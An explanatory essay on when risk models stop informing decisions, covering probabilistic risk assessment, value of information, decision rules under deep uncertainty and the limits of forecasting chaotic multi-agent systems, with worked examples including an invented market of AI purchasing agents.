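# When a sociotechnical risk becomes too complex to assess: criteria for moving from prediction to resilience

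## What it means for a risk to be too complex to assess

A risk model is any explicit procedure that turns assumptions and data into statements about how likely and how bad harms are. Insurers use risk models to set premiums, banks to decide how much capital to hold, and nuclear regulators to decide which changes to a plant they will allow. Regulators and operators pay for these models because the output might change what they do. When it no longer can, they need another basis for choosing safeguards. The usual alternative is resilience, which means preparing to limit damage and recover from it without first predicting which failure will occur. It is hard to say when a model has reached that point. People who call a risk "too complex to assess" may mean any of several problems, some of which leave a risk model usable.

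### A small event tree

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) breaks an accident into steps, gives each step a probability and combines them into a frequency of harm. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses it to assess what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. To estimate likelihood, engineers often draw an event tree. The tree starts from an initiating event, something that upsets normal operation, and branches at each safeguard according to whether the safeguard works.

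Take an imaginary plant that loses its main cooling pump once in ten years on average, a frequency of 0.1 a year. A backup pump should then start, and it fails to do so once in 100 demands. If it fails, a valve should open and let in water from a tank, and the valve fails once in 20. An accident needs both failures, so the frequency is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00005 accidents a year,

or one in 20,000 years. Multiplying like this is legitimate only if the failure of the pump has no bearing on the valve. Now suppose that both run off the same electrical supply and that, because of it, they fail together once in 200 demands. The frequency becomes

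0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 accidents a year,

which is ten times larger.

The pump still fails once in 100 demands and the valve once in 20, but the valve now fails half the time when the pump has failed. An engineer who tested the two separately would get the same results in both versions of the plant, no matter how many tests they ran. Adding a third safeguard that fails independently once in ten demands would cut the original figure from 0.00005 to 0.000005. If the third safeguard relies on the shared supply and fails whenever the other two do, the larger figure stays at 0.0005.

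Nuclear analysts use the term common-cause failure when several safeguards fail from a shared cause. The NRC reports that when analysts calculate how much a lapse at a plant has added to the risk, a raised potential for common-cause failure often accounts for a substantial part of the increase. But somebody has to notice the shared cause and quantify it. Analysts need ten probabilities for ten safeguards that fail independently, but 1,023 if the safeguards may fail in any combination, and most of those combinations will never have happened.

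Having more parts can make a system easier to predict. *Science and Complexity* (Weaver, 1948) explains why using billiard balls. Classical mechanics can predict the motion of one ball and, with much more work, two or three, but ten or fifteen are unmanageable in practice. With millions of balls on an enormous table, a physicist still can't trace any one ball but can calculate how many will hit a stretch of rail each second on average. Life insurers and telephone exchanges rely on the same effect. It holds only while the balls move in what Weaver called a "helter-skelter" way. Balls that start in a row and follow parallel paths never collide, so the statistics of collisions don't apply to them. Weaver called problems in which many factors interlock "organized complexity", and his examples included the price of wheat and the behaviour of a labour union.

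An insurer can therefore price life insurance for a million people more confidently than for a hundred, as long as their deaths are independent. In an epidemic, the deaths become linked even if the number of policyholders stays the same. Weaver still saw hope for problems of organized complexity because mixed teams of scientists had found useful answers to wartime problems such as how to run Atlantic convoys.

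The systems discussed here are mostly sociotechnical systems, meaning machines, people and institutions whose behaviour depends on one another. They contain agents, which are persons, firms, organisms or programs that choose actions and react to what others do. Unlike mechanical parts, agents can also react to a risk assessment. A maintenance manager may well inspect a valve less often because a study has rated it reliable, and the study's figure is then wrong partly because the manager believed it. Links like this can form after the analyst has finished the tree, and no wiring diagram shows them. Unforeseen interaction is also central to the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents.

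### Risk, uncertainty and two kinds of error

Most discussions of what people can assess start from a distinction in the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" only for chances that people can measure, either by calculation, as with dice, or from the record of many similar cases. He used "uncertainty" for chances they cannot measure, generally because the situation is too unusual to have similar cases to count. A pump's failure rate is a risk in this sense if engineers have started thousands of such pumps. The rate at which a pump and valve fail together is closer to an uncertainty, because joint failures are rare and each plant has its own wiring.

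Knight also conceded that the distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty makes "no difference for conduct" when a person faces one isolated case, because the person forms an estimate and acts on it as on any other probability. The only truly isolated cases he could think of were those in which someone's whole fortune or life is at stake. His distinction therefore does not by itself give a regulator a reason to discard the estimates for a one-off disaster.

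The philosopher Dominic Roser goes further, according to the summary of his argument in the *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics*. Policymakers almost always have some probability to hand, Roser argues, and if a poorly supported one is the best available, they should use it. That would make the line between risk and uncertainty irrelevant in practice. (Roser still thinks that they should follow their precautionary intuitions.)

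Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, partly agrees. In *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (2012), he accepts that analysts can assign subjective probabilities under uncertainty. But he argues that these do not combine into a single objective value, so calculation may inform an assessment but should not drive it. Both positions use probabilities, and the remaining disagreement is over how far an assessment should rely on poorly supported ones.

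Stirling's scheme replaces Knight's single distinction with a grid. It sorts states of knowledge by how confident people are about the probabilities and how confident they are about the possible outcomes.

| | Outcomes seem clear | Outcomes seem unclear or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| **Probabilities seem well founded** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **Probabilities lack a firm basis** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

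Ambiguity, the least familiar of these, is disagreement about what counts as harm. Stirling observes that much of the argument over genetically modified crops is about whether to count damage to health, ecosystems, or rural livelihoods, or farmers' loss of control of their seed to patent holders. These disputes can outlast the event because people may agree on what happened but not on whether it was bad. Ignorance covers harms that nobody has identified as possible. Stirling's example is the thinning of the ozone layer, which regulators had not foreseen. Early warnings of it came from outside formal risk assessment.

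He also warns that the grid describes how people regard their knowledge, not the world itself, so two competent engineers may put the same reactor in different boxes. The grid is therefore useful for describing a disagreement, but it is a poor test of when to stop trusting a model. The term deep uncertainty explicitly includes disagreement. It means that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities to put into it.

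For checking a particular model, it is more useful to separate input error, which comes from badly measured numbers, from model error, which comes from a wrong structure. If the backup pump actually fails once in 50 demands, the first event tree is out by a factor of two, and more test starts will correct this input error. The assumption that the pump and valve fail independently was a model error that put the answer out by a factor of ten, and more testing of each part separately would never have exposed it. *The social amplification of risk framework*, a paper on how societies respond to hazards, makes the general point that more data may not reduce an uncertainty, depending on its source.

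The NRC's guidance on uncertainty, NUREG-1855, makes much the same distinction between "parameter" and "model" uncertainty, though it acknowledges that changing a parameter sometimes amounts to a small change in the model. Model uncertainty arises when there are several defensible ways to represent what happens and none is clearly more correct than another. One example is how the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps behave when cooling is lost. Analysts usually choose one representation and check how much the result changes under the others. The guidance also covers "completeness" uncertainty, which comes from contributors to risk that the model omits.

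### Four ways a risk model can fail to inform

The most obvious failure is that a model's forecasts lose accuracy over time. An event tree built from last year's plant becomes outdated as crews, suppliers and procedures change. Accuracy can decline much faster where agents react to one another. The forecast horizon is how far ahead a forecast stays accurate enough for a stated purpose. A model with a short horizon can still be good for choices that take effect within that time.

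In other cases the structure is wrong, as with the shared electrical supply, so the answer is already wrong when the analyst delivers it.

A risk can also be too complex to assess because nobody can check the model. The best-known case is the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) of October 1975, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission directed the three-year, $3 million effort to estimate the chance of an accident that had never happened. According to the NRC's history of the study, limited data made the calculations uncertain, but the executive summary presented the very low probabilities with a confidence that hid this uncertainty. In response to heavy criticism, the NRC set up an outside review in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis.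 When the interviewer on *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, asked Lewis whether the findings might be right with no way of measuring whether they were, he answered, "That's exactly right." His committee had no reason to think that the study had put the risk too high or too low, but it was sure that the study had greatly understated its own uncertainty.

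The imaginary plant illustrates why checking is so hard. A hundred such plants would average one accident every 200 years if the lower figure is right, and one every 20 years if the higher one is. The chance that they all run for 20 years without an accident is about 90% on the lower figure and 37% on the higher. Such a record would favour the lower figure by a factor of only about two and a half, which is weak evidence for choosing between figures that differ tenfold.

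Finally, perhaps no result the model could give would change the decision. Suppose a regulator licenses any plant with an estimated accident frequency below 0.001 a year. If the model estimates 0.00005 and the true frequency is 0.0005, the plant passes either way, so an expensive study to remove the tenfold error would be wasted. If the limit were 0.0001, the same error would lead the regulator to license a plant that should be refused. A model is decision-relevant if some result it could plausibly give would lead to a different option. Decision theorists quantify this as the value of information. Similarly, under the NRC's guidance, a model uncertainty is "key" only if a credible alternative assumption could affect the decision.

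This failure is easy to overlook because it can occur even when the model is accurate. An analyst might estimate the accident frequency correctly to two digits without changing the regulator's decision, because the law requires the same safeguards whatever the frequency or because only one option is affordable.

An imprecise model can still be enough to make a decision. A frequency estimate of between 0.0005 and 0.05 a year is vague by most standards, but if the limit is 0.0001, it is enough to show that the risk is too high, because the whole range lies above the limit. A model can also be useful for reasons other than its headline number. Lewis's committee commended the method of WASH-1400 but criticized the study as overconfident, and the NRC credits the study with a large contribution to the quantitative side of its regulation. An engineer who learns from an event tree that the pump and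 the valve share a supply can give the valve its own without having to believe the figure of 0.0005.

### Prediction-based and resilience-based governance

Prediction-based governance sets permissions and safeguards according to the estimated probability and size of harms. A licensing limit on accident frequency is one example. Resilience-based governance chooses safeguards that limit damage and speed recovery across many possible failures, without relying on estimates of how likely each failure is. For example, a rule could require every plant to keep portable pumps and generators in a separate building, so that operators can restore cooling regardless of what caused the installed equipment to fail.

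Some writers treat the choice between prediction and resilience as a choice between two kinds of problem. Scoones (2019), in *What is Uncertainty and Why Does it Matter?*, argues that risk assessment is good for designing a bridge or a road but fails in complex, interconnected systems where people dispute the aims and cannot know the outcomes. Scoones would replace control by experts with more tentative, adaptive government. This is a fair warning about false confidence, but it is too coarse a rule for sorting problems. A nuclear plant is about as interconnected as engineered systems get, and its regulators still find probabilistic risk assessment useful.

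The NRC refuses to rely on PRA alone. Its guidance lists five principles for judging a proposed change to a plant's licence. The change must meet current regulations, be consistent with defence in depth (several layers of protection, so that no single failure is enough to cause an accident), keep adequate safety margins, have an acceptable effect on estimated risk, and be monitored afterwards. Only the fourth principle requires an estimate of accident frequency. When engineers know that the PRA omits something, such as earthquakes, they may extend it or use a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that the omitted risk is too small to matter. No analysis can cover failure modes that nobody has thought of, so for those the NRC relies on defence in depth, safety margins and monitoring.

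Most regulatory regimes combine risk estimates with other safeguards, so a regulator who loses confidence in a risk model seldom has to build a replacement from scratch. The regulator must decide how much weight to shift from the estimate to the other safeguards, and what observation should be enough to justify the shift.

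## Decision theory: would a better risk estimate change the choice?

Decision theorists measure the worth of a better risk estimate by its value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before choosing, compared with choosing now. To calculate it, they need the possible actions, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and the value of each action in each state. The main objection to the method is that nobody can supply all of these for a complex system. The method is easiest to follow in a small case where they are known.

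### What a test is worth

Canessa, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues (2015), in *When do we need more data?*, explain the method with an imaginary frog. A threatened species lives at one place in a protected area, and its managers could move 50 animals to a new site to start a second population. The danger is chytrid, a fungus that biologists have linked to the decline and extinction of amphibians around the world. The managers want as many frogs as possible after ten years, and they expect these numbers:

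| | Fungus at the new site | No fungus |
|---|---|---|
| **Move 50 frogs** | 55 | 135 |
| **Leave them** | 100 | 100 |

They put the probability of fungus at 0.5. Moving the frogs then has an expected value of 0.5 × 55 + 0.5 × 135 = 95, compared with 100 for not moving them, so they should leave the frogs where they are.

Suppose someone could tell the managers for certain whether the fungus is there. They would leave the frogs if it was and move them if it wasn't, for an average of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 135 = 117.5. Certainty is therefore worth 17.5 frogs. In general, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is

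EVPI = Eₛ[maxₐ V(a, s)] − maxₐ Eₛ[V(a, s)],

where V(a, s) is the value of action a in state s, Eₛ is the average over states weighted by their probabilities, and maxₐ picks the best action. Only the order of the two operations differs. With perfect information the managers learn the state and then pick the best action for it, and without it they must pick one action that does well on average.

Real tests make mistakes. The managers could swab another amphibian at the new site and run a genetic test, which detects the fungus 73% of the time when it is present and gives the all-clear 94% of the time when it is absent. A positive result, which has a probability of about 0.4, would raise the probability of fungus from 0.5 to 0.92, and the managers would leave the frogs as they had planned. A negative result would lower it to 0.22. Moving the frogs would then give 117.4 on average, so they would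 change their minds. The test is worth

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 117.4 − 100 = 10.4 frogs.

This is the expected value of sample information (EVSI). If x stands for the result of the test, the formula is

EVSI = Eₓ{maxₐ Eₛ|ₓ[V(a, s)]} − maxₐ Eₛ[V(a, s)],

where Eₛ|ₓ is the average over states using the probabilities as they stand after result x. EVSI can never exceed EVPI, so if perfect information would not repay the cost of a study, no real study will.

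The test's value of 10.4 frogs assumes that managers put the probability of fungus at 0.5 before testing. Canessa and colleagues calculate that the same test, with the same error rates, is worth nothing if that probability is below 0.06 or above 0.74. (Recomputing from their figures gives an upper limit nearer 0.73.) Below the lower limit, moving the frogs would still be the better choice after a positive result. Above the upper limit, even a negative result would not make moving them safe enough.

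A study's expected value can also hide a large chance that it won't change the decision. *Beyond expected values* (Akinlotan, Warne and colleagues, 2023) returns to the frog example and shows that the test has a 40% chance of changing nothing, because a positive result only confirms the existing plan. The paper puts the test's expected value at 10.4 frogs, with a standard deviation of 8.4. A manager who can fund only one study might prefer one that is more likely to change the plan, even if its expected value is lower.

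It is also difficult to price information for a decision maker who dislikes risk, as most regulators of disasters presumably do. One method measures how much the information raises expected utility, and another measures the most the decision maker would pay for it. Gruet (2026) reports in *Your Company Could be Buying the Wrong Information* that Ali Abbas and Gordon Hazen proved the two methods agree only when the decision maker is indifferent to risk. Abbas recommends the second measure, called the buying price, because an organization can compare it across departments with different amounts at stake.

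### An invented market for purchasing agents

The frog managers had only two options. A regulator can often add a third, which is to allow the activity with safeguards that limit the damage.

Suppose that companies want AI agents to buy supplies for them on a shared market. The regulator's fear is a cascade, in which the agents react to one another's orders until deliveries break down. The regulator can let the agents in freely, let them in with spending caps and automatic halts, or keep them out. All the numbers in this example are invented, in arbitrary units of benefit to the public:

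| | Market stays stable | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| **Free entry** | +100 | −2,000 |
| **Caps and halts** | +80 | −100 |
| **No entry** | 0 | 0 |

If the probability of a cascade is 10%, the expected values are

free entry: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −110
caps and halts: 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 100 = 62
no entry: 0.

The regulator should choose caps. With perfect information, it would allow free entry if the market was going to be stable and no entry if it wasn't, for an average of 0.9 × 100 = 90. Perfect information is therefore worth 90 − 62 = 28. If caps were unavailable, the regulator would keep the agents out and get 0, so the same information would be worth 90.

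EVPI is the average payoff with perfect information minus the best average payoff without it. Caps are not the best choice in either state, so a regulator with perfect information would never use them, and its average stays at 90. But caps raise the best average without that information from 0 to 62, so EVPI falls from 90 to 28. Adding any compromise that is never the best choice in hindsight can lower EVPI but can't raise it. A resilient option is usually a compromise of this kind, because its safeguards reduce the payoff when nothing goes wrong and prevent only some of the damage when something does.

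A better risk model would be worth less than 28, because 28 is the value of knowing whether a cascade will happen, and a model normally supplies only a better probability. Caps beat free entry if the probability of a cascade is above 20/1,920, or about 1%, and they beat no entry if it is below 80/180, or about 44%. If the whole range of an estimate lies between 1% and 44%, narrowing it further cannot change the choice.

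A study might be expected to put the probability at either 2% or 18%, with equal chances. Without caps, the regulator would choose free entry if the probability were below 100/2,100, or about 4.8%, and no entry otherwise. It would therefore open the market after a finding of 2%, for an expected value of 58, and keep the agents out after a finding of 18%. The study would be worth half of 58, or 29. If caps were available, the regulator would choose them after either finding, so the study would be worth nothing.

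A resilient option need not lower the value of all information. *Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2022) identifies when adding an option makes every possible piece of information at least as valuable as before, whatever the decision maker believes at the start. In its example, a doctor sees an injured hand that may be sprained or broken and can either put it in a cast or do nothing. Adding surgery, which is best only if the doctor is confident of a displaced fracture, has this effect. Adding a mild treatment of stretching exercises does not, because a doctor who thinks a sprain and a break equally likely would now prescribe exercises, and weak evidence either way would no longer change that choice.

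Caps resemble the exercises, since they replace free entry at some probabilities and no entry at others. But near the edge of the range where caps are the best choice, they make some weak evidence more valuable, because they give the regulator a milder response to warnings that don't justify a ban. Suppose the regulator starts at 1%, where free entry is narrowly best, and a monitor has a one-in-four chance of giving a warning that raises the probability to 3%, while no warning would lower it to 0.33%. Without caps, the warning would be useless, because free entry still beats no entry at 3%. If caps were available, the regulator would switch to them and gain an expected 37.6 each time the warning came, so the monitor would be worth 9.4.

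The regulator also needs to know how well the caps work. If a cascade under caps would cost 1,000 instead of 100, caps would be the best choice only if the probability of a cascade were between about 2% and 7.4%, and at 10% the regulator should keep the agents out. The resilient option therefore shifts some of the need for prediction from the probability of a cascade to the damage it would do despite the safeguards. That damage may be easier to estimate, because engineers can test a halt without waiting for a disaster, but the regulator shouldn't assume that it is.

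The value of research generally depends on the payoffs, which scientists don't set. *Using social values in the prioritization of research* (Falcy, 2021) compares two ways of choosing what to study about steelhead, a migratory trout. Survival rates in each of the first three years of life are equally important when ranked by their effect on population growth, but when they are ranked by their effect on the choice of harvest rate, the order depends on how society weighs a larger catch against a shrinking population. In a second model, precise knowledge of the fish's productivity is worth less when society is more lenient about missing the ideal harvest. A regulator therefore has to decide how bad each mistake would be before working out which uncertainty is worth reducing.

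### Why the value often comes out low

Ecologists who calculate the value of information often find that more data would hardly help, which contradicts the intuition of people who collect data for a living. In *Why shouldn't I collect more data?*, Holden, Akinlotan and colleagues (2024) investigated why. They derived the value of information exactly for problems with two actions and two states, then simulated 10 million larger problems.

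In the simulated problems with two actions and two states, the value was zero half of the time, when one action was at least as good as the other in both states. This is about what one would expect with random payoffs, since the action that is better in one state has an even chance of being better in the other too.

When the value of perfect information is positive, it depends on the probabilities and on the gap between the two actions in each state. Moving the frogs loses 45 more animals than leaving them if the fungus is present, and leaving them loses 35 more than moving them if it is absent. If p is the probability of fungus, perfect information is worth the smaller of 45p and 35(1 − p) frogs, because the managers already choose the action with the lower expected loss. At p = 0.5 the value is again 17.5 frogs, and it never exceeds 19.7 at any p. Holden and colleagues prove that with two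 actions and two states the value is at most half the larger gap, which here is 22.5.

They also found that the value tended to rise with the number of states and actions, which is a reason not to assume that information matters less as a system becomes more complicated. In the market example, the value fell because the option the regulator added was a compromise that did tolerably well in both states.

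In practice, too, better information is sometimes worth a lot. *Quantifying the impact of uncertainty on threat management for biodiversity* (Nicol, Brazill-Boast and colleagues, 2019) compared managing each of 20 threats with doing nothing, for 976 listed species and ecological communities in New South Wales, Australia. With current knowledge, the best choice raised a species' chance of persisting by an average of 3.3 percentage points. Removing all uncertainty would increase that gain to 12.6 points, so perfect information was worth 9.3 points. It was worth most for frequent fires (14.8 points) and a pathogen that attacks plants (14.4), where experts were very unsure how species would respond.

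Yet knowing exactly how well management reduces a threat was worth almost nothing. Because doing nothing never reduces a threat, managers would take any action they knew would reduce it, however slightly. Learning how the species would respond was worth more, about 6 points, because some might do better if people left them alone. Nicol and colleagues warn that their result for effectiveness is partly an artefact of allowing only two choices. Managers choosing between two threats might well want to know which one they could reduce more. The 9.3 points are an upper bound because no actual study removes all uncertainty, and Nicol and colleagues note that the effects of fire are notoriously hard to determine.

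Williams and Johnson (2015) argue in *Value of information in natural resource management* that a low value of information does not justify ending monitoring. In their example, managers of the pink-footed goose want to allow as much hunting as they can while keeping the population near 60,000, and they are considering nine models of how the geese survive and reproduce. Knowing which model is right would improve results by only 3.0%. Most of that gain comes from understanding survival (2.2%), and very little from understanding reproduction (0.1%).

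But those figures assume that the managers keep counting geese each year and adjusting the hunt. The 3.0% is what they would gain from knowing more on top of this, so it can help them decide whether to add monitoring but not whether to end it. The figures are also averages, and the value of knowing more varies with the size of the population. When the population is small, a light hunt is best under every model, so it hardly matters which is right. The value is highest when the population is close to the target, because the best choice then depends on which model is right.

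The same caution applies to the imaginary market. A better estimate of the probability of a cascade may have no value, but the automatic halts work only if something detects that a cascade has begun. If a regulator cut its monitoring because the forecast no longer mattered, it would disable the halts, which are the reason the forecast doesn't matter.

### When free information does harm

In all the examples so far, information never had negative value. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that using free information before choosing never lowers the expected result for a decision maker who assigns precise probabilities, updates them by the standard rule and maximizes expected utility. It raises the expected result whenever the information might change the choice.

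*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) gives a plain version of the proof. It can be laid out as a table with a row for each action, a column for each possible finding, and the expected utility of the action given that finding in each cell. Someone who chooses without learning must pick one row and gets its average. Someone who learns first can pick the best entry in whichever column comes up, so their average is at least as high as that of any single row. A particular finding may still be bad news, because the theorem concerns what to expect before the finding arrives.

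The theorem can fail when probabilities are imprecise, as Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld showed in 2008. Bradley and Steele illustrate the problem with two urns, X and Y. Someone tosses a coin to choose an urn, draws a marble from it, and offers a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. If X holds ten black marbles and Y ten white ones, the bet has an expected value of 1. Learning which urn was chosen raises this to 1.5, because the gambler can decline the bet when the urn is Y.

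Now suppose that each urn holds ten marbles and that ten of the twenty are black, but the gambler has no idea how the colors are divided between the urns. Before the gambler learns which urn it is, the probability of black is exactly 0.5, because a shortage of black marbles in one urn means an equal surplus in the other, and the bet is again worth 1. Afterward, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, whether the urn is X or Y. Philosophers call this widening of the range "dilation". A cautious gambler who judges every option by its lowest expected value would then refuse the bet and get nothing. Foreseeing this, the gambler would pay anything up to 1 not to be told which urn it is.

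A regulator could be in the same position. It might know how often purchasing agents misbehave across the industry but not how the misbehaving agents are distributed among suppliers. Learning which supplier a company uses would then replace a firm estimate of the company's risk with a wide range.

Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, accept that it can be better to ignore relevant information when a set of probabilities represents the uncertainty. Bradley and Steele think it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, and would rather give up the cautious rule. They favour a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if another is better under every probability in the set, and prove that it never requires such a payment. However, the rule sometimes allows one, and it permits so many options that it gives a regulator little guidance. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the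 Evidence*, defends imprecise probabilities differently, arguing that a rational person who holds them still defers to the judgement of their better-informed self, and in that sense still values evidence.

For regulators, a more common exception is probably that people react to what the regulator learns. Good's theorem assumes that learning changes nothing else. Suppose, in the market without caps, that the regulator has allowed free entry at a cascade probability of 2%, which is worth 58. A free public study confirms the 2%. Reassured companies then run down their spare stock, which raises the probability to 6%. Free entry would now be worth 100 − 2,100 × 0.06 = −26, so the regulator closes the market and gets 0. The study has reduced the value by 58, even though it was accurate. If caps had been available and the companies had reacted in the same way, the value would have fallen only from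 76.4 to 69.2. The resilient option makes the regulator less dependent on the forecast and reduces the harm that the forecast can do by changing behaviour.

### Choosing without agreed probabilities

The most serious objection to these calculations is that they require a known set of possible states and a prior probability for each, which deep uncertainty rules out. An ecologist can list two states for a pond, fungus or no fungus, and take a prior from the infection rate of ponds nearby. Nobody has a comparable record for thousands of new AI agents in a new market, and nobody can be sure that "stable" and "cascade" cover everything that might happen. If the priors are guesses, the calculated value of information is also a guess. The calculation could even do harm by making a regulator too confident about how much it can leave unknown.

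Roser's advice to use the best available probability would let the calculation go ahead but wouldn't settle a dispute between experts. Threshold analysis handles such disputes better. The regulator calculates the probabilities at which its choice would change, such as the 1% and 44% thresholds for caps, and then asks only whether the true probability is above or below each one. An expert who puts the risk of a cascade at 3% and one who puts it at 30% should both vote for caps, because both estimates fall between the thresholds. They don't need to resolve their disagreement or agree on a prior. Robust decision making applies a similar idea to many scenarios at once.

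Thresholds also indicate how much evidence a policy change would need. To justify free entry, the regulator would have to show that the probability of a cascade is below about 1% in each period. If periods were independent and conditions never changed, the regulator would need about 290 consecutive periods without a cascade to rule out a higher probability with 95% confidence. The agents change with every software update, so no such record will be available. Evidence that the probability is above 44% would accumulate within a few periods. The regulator can therefore expect to learn when caps are failing long before it could learn that they are unnecessary.

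Threshold analysis cannot find a state that is missing from the list. Suppose the automatic halts could strand deliveries of medicine, at a cost of 1,500, and nobody has thought of this. If the probability of a cascade is otherwise 10%, a 4% chance of this accident would be enough to make caps worse than no entry. The regulator's thresholds would still appear to leave the same margin for error. This would be a model error, like overlooking the shared electrical supply in the cooling plant.

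A regulator could ignore probabilities and choose the option with the least bad worst case. In the invented market, that means no entry, however unlikely a cascade is. The regulator could instead minimize the largest regret, meaning the shortfall from what would have been best in hindsight. Free entry could fall short by 2,000, while caps and no entry could each fall short by 100, so those two tie. Regret is more useful for deciding when to stop gathering evidence. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) uses a regret criterion to calculate how strong the evidence should be before a decision maker stops collecting data. Over five rounds of data collection, the required strength falls as fewer rounds remain and as further data become more expensive.

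Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, propose a rule for someone who has some models, takes them seriously, and suspects that all of them are wrong. Call the set of models Q. For each option f, the decision maker calculates

V(f) = minₚ { Eₚ[u(f)] + min c(p, q) },

where Eₚ[u(f)] is the expected utility of the option under some probability distribution p, and the inner minimum is taken over the models q in Q. The distribution p can be anything, including one that no model supports. The term c(p, q) is a penalty that grows with the distance between p and q. The decision maker thus looks for the distribution that would make the option turn out worst, but discounts distributions that are far from every model. The option with the highest V wins.

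In the most convenient version, the penalty is a number λ times the relative entropy of p and q, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. A small λ penalizes distant distributions only lightly, so it represents a strong fear that the models are wrong. With an infinite λ, the decision maker considers only the listed models and prepares for the worst of them.

In the same invented market, suppose a single model puts the probability of a cascade at 0.5%. Ordinary expected value favours free entry, by 89.5 to 79.1. With λ = 1,000, the worst-case distribution for free entry has a cascade probability of about 3.9%. After the penalty, free entry scores 64.8 and caps score 79.0, so the regulator would choose caps. It still uses its model but allows for error, which lowers the score for free entry much more than the score for caps because an error would do more harm under free entry.

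This improves on assuming that the model is right, but the regulator still has to choose λ and can't use the existing data to determine how wrong the model is in ways nobody has considered. The list of states is also still fixed. Under relative entropy, the penalty is infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability under every model. The rule therefore protects against wrong probabilities, even badly wrong ones, but not against the halt that strands the medicine if no model includes that halt.

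## Mathematics: how far ahead interacting agents can be predicted

The regulator of the imaginary market worked with the probability of a cascade. It would have to forecast the agents' actions step by step to know that a cascade would start on Thursday. Mathematicians have found limits on such forecasts that apply even when the forecaster knows the rules of the system exactly. Some limits come from the growth of small measurement errors, and others from the amount of calculation a forecast takes.

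### The forecast horizon

A chaotic system follows fixed rules within bounded limits, but small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. If δ is the error in measuring the starting state and λ is the growth rate, the error after time t is about δe^(λt). The forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest tolerable value, Δ. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the forecast horizon:

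T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Mathematicians call λ the Lyapunov exponent. Better measurement lowers δ, but the horizon depends only on the logarithm of δ. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, to the horizon, however good the measurements already were. If errors double every day, λ is 0.69 a day, and each thousandfold improvement adds about ten days.

*How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (Angelidis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard example called the logistic map, which repeatedly turns a number x between 0 and 1 into 4x(1 − x). Errors double at each step on average, so λ = ln 2. If the true starting value is 0.3 but it is measured as 0.3001, the formula gives a horizon of about ten steps for a tolerable error of 0.1. The actual gap first exceeds 0.1 at step 11, when the two values are 0.166 and 0.038, and at step 12 they are 0.554 and 0.147.

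The same limit applies to computers because they round numbers. Angelidis and colleagues show that each extra decimal digit of precision lets a computer predict only about 3.3 more steps. An exact formula gives the value after n steps, but it doesn't help because it multiplies the rounding error by 2ⁿ.

A regulator can also use the formula in reverse, to find the precision it needs for a given warning time. If errors double daily, the starting measurements must be 128 times more precise than the forecast for a week's notice, and about a billion times more precise for a month's. If software agents reacted in the same way as people but ten times faster, the horizon would be a tenth as long, though that might still be enough for an operator who can halt trading in a minute.

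### Learning in random games

Whether interacting agents behave chaotically depends on how they react to one another. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) simulates two players who repeatedly play the same game and learn from the results. Each player has 50 possible moves, which makes 2,500 combinations. For every combination, Galla and Farmer drew each player's payoff at random from a normal distribution, then kept the payoffs fixed. Γ sets the correlation between the two players' payoffs. At Γ = −1 one player wins whatever the other loses, and at Γ = 0 the payoffs are independent.

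Each player keeps a score Q for every move and updates it by the rule

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + the move's average payoff against the opponent's current mix of moves.

The player then chooses each move with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), but the learning rule itself is deterministic. The parameter α is the rate of memory loss. At α = 0 players give all past rounds equal weight, and at α = 1 they remember only the latest. β sets how strongly they favour moves with high scores.

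Play settled down when the players had short memories and nearly opposite interests. When they had long memories and nearly independent payoffs, the probabilities of their moves usually cycled or varied chaotically. In the most complex case, a move could be popular for a while and at other times have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷². The players' total payoff alternated between quiet periods and bursts of large changes, much as financial markets do.

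Some of this behaviour would still be predictable. If the motion involves only a few independent quantities, an observer can predict it by finding similar moments in the past and seeing what followed. With many such quantities, close matches are too rare to find in any reasonable amount of data. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are therefore unlearnable by any method. They also note that learning parameters fitted to laboratory experiments suggest that people may play near or inside the chaotic region, although most of those experiments used games with few moves.

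Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the model to any number of players, p. When payoffs are independent and each player has very many moves, play settles at a single equilibrium only if

α/β > √(e(p − 1)),

where e is about 2.72. The condition becomes harder to meet as players join:

| Players | Smallest α/β for play to settle | Memory loss per round if β = 0.05 |
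|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 8% |
| 10 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 100 | 16.4 | 82% |

(The derivation assumes that α and β are small, so the 82% is only a rough guide.)

A fluctuation in one player's strategy disturbs the payoffs of all the others, so each player receives p − 1 disturbances. Because the payoffs are random, these disturbances partly cancel, and their combined size grows in proportion to √(p − 1), which explains the square root. Forgetting damps the disturbances, so players in a larger game have to forget faster for play to settle. When payoffs are independent or negatively correlated, the range of settings in which play settles shrinks towards zero as the number of players increases.

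Sanders and colleagues could check this directly only in small games. A game with ten players and ten moves each would need 100 billion payoffs, so the simulations stopped at five players with four moves each. In these small games, the theory consistently put the boundary at higher rates of memory loss than the simulations did, so it overstated how unstable the games were. Theory and simulation matched much better for two players with 50 moves each.

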